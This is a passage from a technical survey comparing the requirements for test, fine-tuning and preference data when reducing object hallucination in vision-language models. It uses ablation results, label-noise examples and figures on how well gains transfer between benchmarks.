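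Averaged over five measures from Object HalBench and AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination score fell from 25.2 to 3.7. The experiments with parts replaced are more informative:

| Change to the method | Average hallucination score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| A different image generator (three tried) | 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Captions from a different model (three tried) | 4.3 to 5.1 |
| Cropped copies instead of generated images | 4.8 |
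| No hint at all | 7.1 |
| Final descriptions from a different model (three tried) | 11.2 to 16.0 |

The source of the descriptions matters far more than the source of the images. Even descriptions from GPT-5 mini, a much stronger model, gave a score of 15.6. Cropping gave about 70% of the improvement that generated images gave over no hint.

The gains are smaller for newer models. The same method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 85%, but reduced the scores of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5, mPLUG-Owl3 and Kimi-VL by only 12% to 25%.

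Yang and colleagues point out that training on pairs of the model's own answers teaches it little about an error that both answers share, such as when both descriptions include a dog that isn't in the image. This approach also requires a reliable way to rank the answers. To do this, *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) trains a classifier that estimates the probability that each answer contains a hallucination.

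### How the requirements differ

| | Test data | Fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Very high | Moderate, if errors are scattered | The better answer must usually be better, not perfect |
| Match to real frequencies | Needed for an error rate | Not needed, but "yes" and "no" must balance | Not needed |
| Coverage of rare cases | Enough of each to measure | As wide as possible | Wide, especially where the model errs |
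| Independence from the model and generator | High | Low | Very low for the model |
| Secrecy and reuse | Private, used sparingly | Public and reusable | Reusable, but outdated once the model changes |
| Difficulty | A range, including easy items | Mostly items the model gets wrong | Questions on which its answers vary |
| How success is judged | Agreement with an independent measure of errors | Fewer errors on independent tests | The same, with answers that stay informative |

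**Label accuracy.** Judging by the volunteers' votes, perhaps one in seven of GHOST's "no" images for Qwen2.5-VL does show the object. The other six are still useful for training, and scattered errors largely cancel out over thousands of examples. On a leaderboard, they don't cancel out and can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 2% of a test's "no" labels are wrong. Model A hallucinates on 1% of absent objects and detects 90% of the mislabelled ones, so its measured hallucination rate is 2.8%. Model B hallucinates twice as often but detects only 30% of the mislabelled objects, so its measured rate is 2.6% and it ranks above Model A. Systematic errors are harmful in training too. If an object detector never labels vans as cars, a model trained on its labels may learn the same rule.

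Training data doesn't have to match how often objects appear in real photographs. DASH uses two "yes" examples for every "no", and GHOST uses equal numbers, although most objects are absent from most photographs. A test with such a mixture can still compare models, but its overall error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in real use unless researchers weight the items by how often they occur there.

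Training data should include extra examples of rare cases because the model has seen few of them. A test set also needs enough rare cases to measure the model's performance on them, which usually means over-sampling them and reporting those results separately.

Training and test data differ most clearly in how independent they should be of the model. A test should not depend on the mistakes of the model it evaluates, but preference data works best when it comes from the model being trained. The choice of generator also seems to matter less in training than in testing. Changing it lowered ViPSy's score by less than a point, while the older generator in BLEnD-Vis lowered models' scores by 21 points.

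Training data can be published and used repeatedly; GHOST went through its data six times. A test loses value each time developers use it to make a decision, even if no model ever trains on it. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose a configuration by its POPE score, POPE became part of the training process. Keeping a test secret therefore protects it from being trained on, but not from losing value as developers use it to make decisions.

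Training and test data also need different levels of **difficulty**. A model learns almost nothing from items it always gets right, but leaving them out of a test exaggerates its error rate. Preference data needs questions that the same model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and there are few of these for good models. If a model hallucinates in only one description in 1,000, sampling eight descriptions per image produces both a correct and a hallucinated one for less than 1% of images. This may be one reason ViPSy's gains are smaller on newer models.

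Finally, training data succeeds if it improves the model's performance elsewhere, even if it doesn't measure anything itself. ViPSy's cropped photographs, for example, help produce useful preference pairs but couldn't be used to measure how often a model hallucinates.

### When one pipeline supplies both training and test items

HaloQuest's training and test questions come from the same image sources, instructions and filters. Keeping the images separate would prevent a model from memorising answers, but the model could still learn how the questions were made. In the test set, 425 of the 608 questions have a false premise or insufficient context. A model that always replied that the picture doesn't show what the question asks about could get up to 70% right, twice the score of the best fine-tuned model. Nothing suggests that the fine-tuned models give this reply every time, but their gains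 on HaloQuest's own test can't show how much they learned to rely on it.

DASH gives a rough idea of how quickly gains fade outside the pipeline. The table shows the share of its original errors that PaliGemma no longer made after the second round of training:

| Test | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|
| Held-out clusters from DASH | 58% |
| Absent objects in DASH-B | 26% |
| AMBER's questions about existence | 32% |
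| R-Bench, another hallucination benchmark | 1% |
| POPE | −6% (more errors) |

The first figure is inflated because DASH selected those images for fooling PaliGemma with one particular question. Rewording the question, without any training, made the model answer "no" to about 28% of such images. DASH-B is a harder test of transfer because it kept only images on which Llama 3.2 Vision and a Qwen2-VL model both answered "yes", while an image could enter the training set only if both answered "no". People also checked DASH-B's labels.

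That human check guards against errors shared by the training and test labels, which more test items would not reveal. If the same detector labels both sets and misses the same kinds of vans in each, a model trained on those labels scores higher for repeating the detector's mistakes, even as its answers get worse.

A researcher with two independent pipelines, A and B, can measure the effect directly. For example, training on A might raise a model's score by 30 points on A's test and 8 on B's, while training on B might raise it by 25 points on B's test and 9 on A's. Then 21 of the 30 points on A's test would depend on having trained on A, and 17 of the 25 on B's test would depend on having trained on B. The remaining 8 or 9 points would carry over between pipelines, but they could come from something the pipelines share, such as yes/no questions. They would count as evidence about hallucination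 in photographs only if the improvement also appeared in free descriptions of ordinary photographs.
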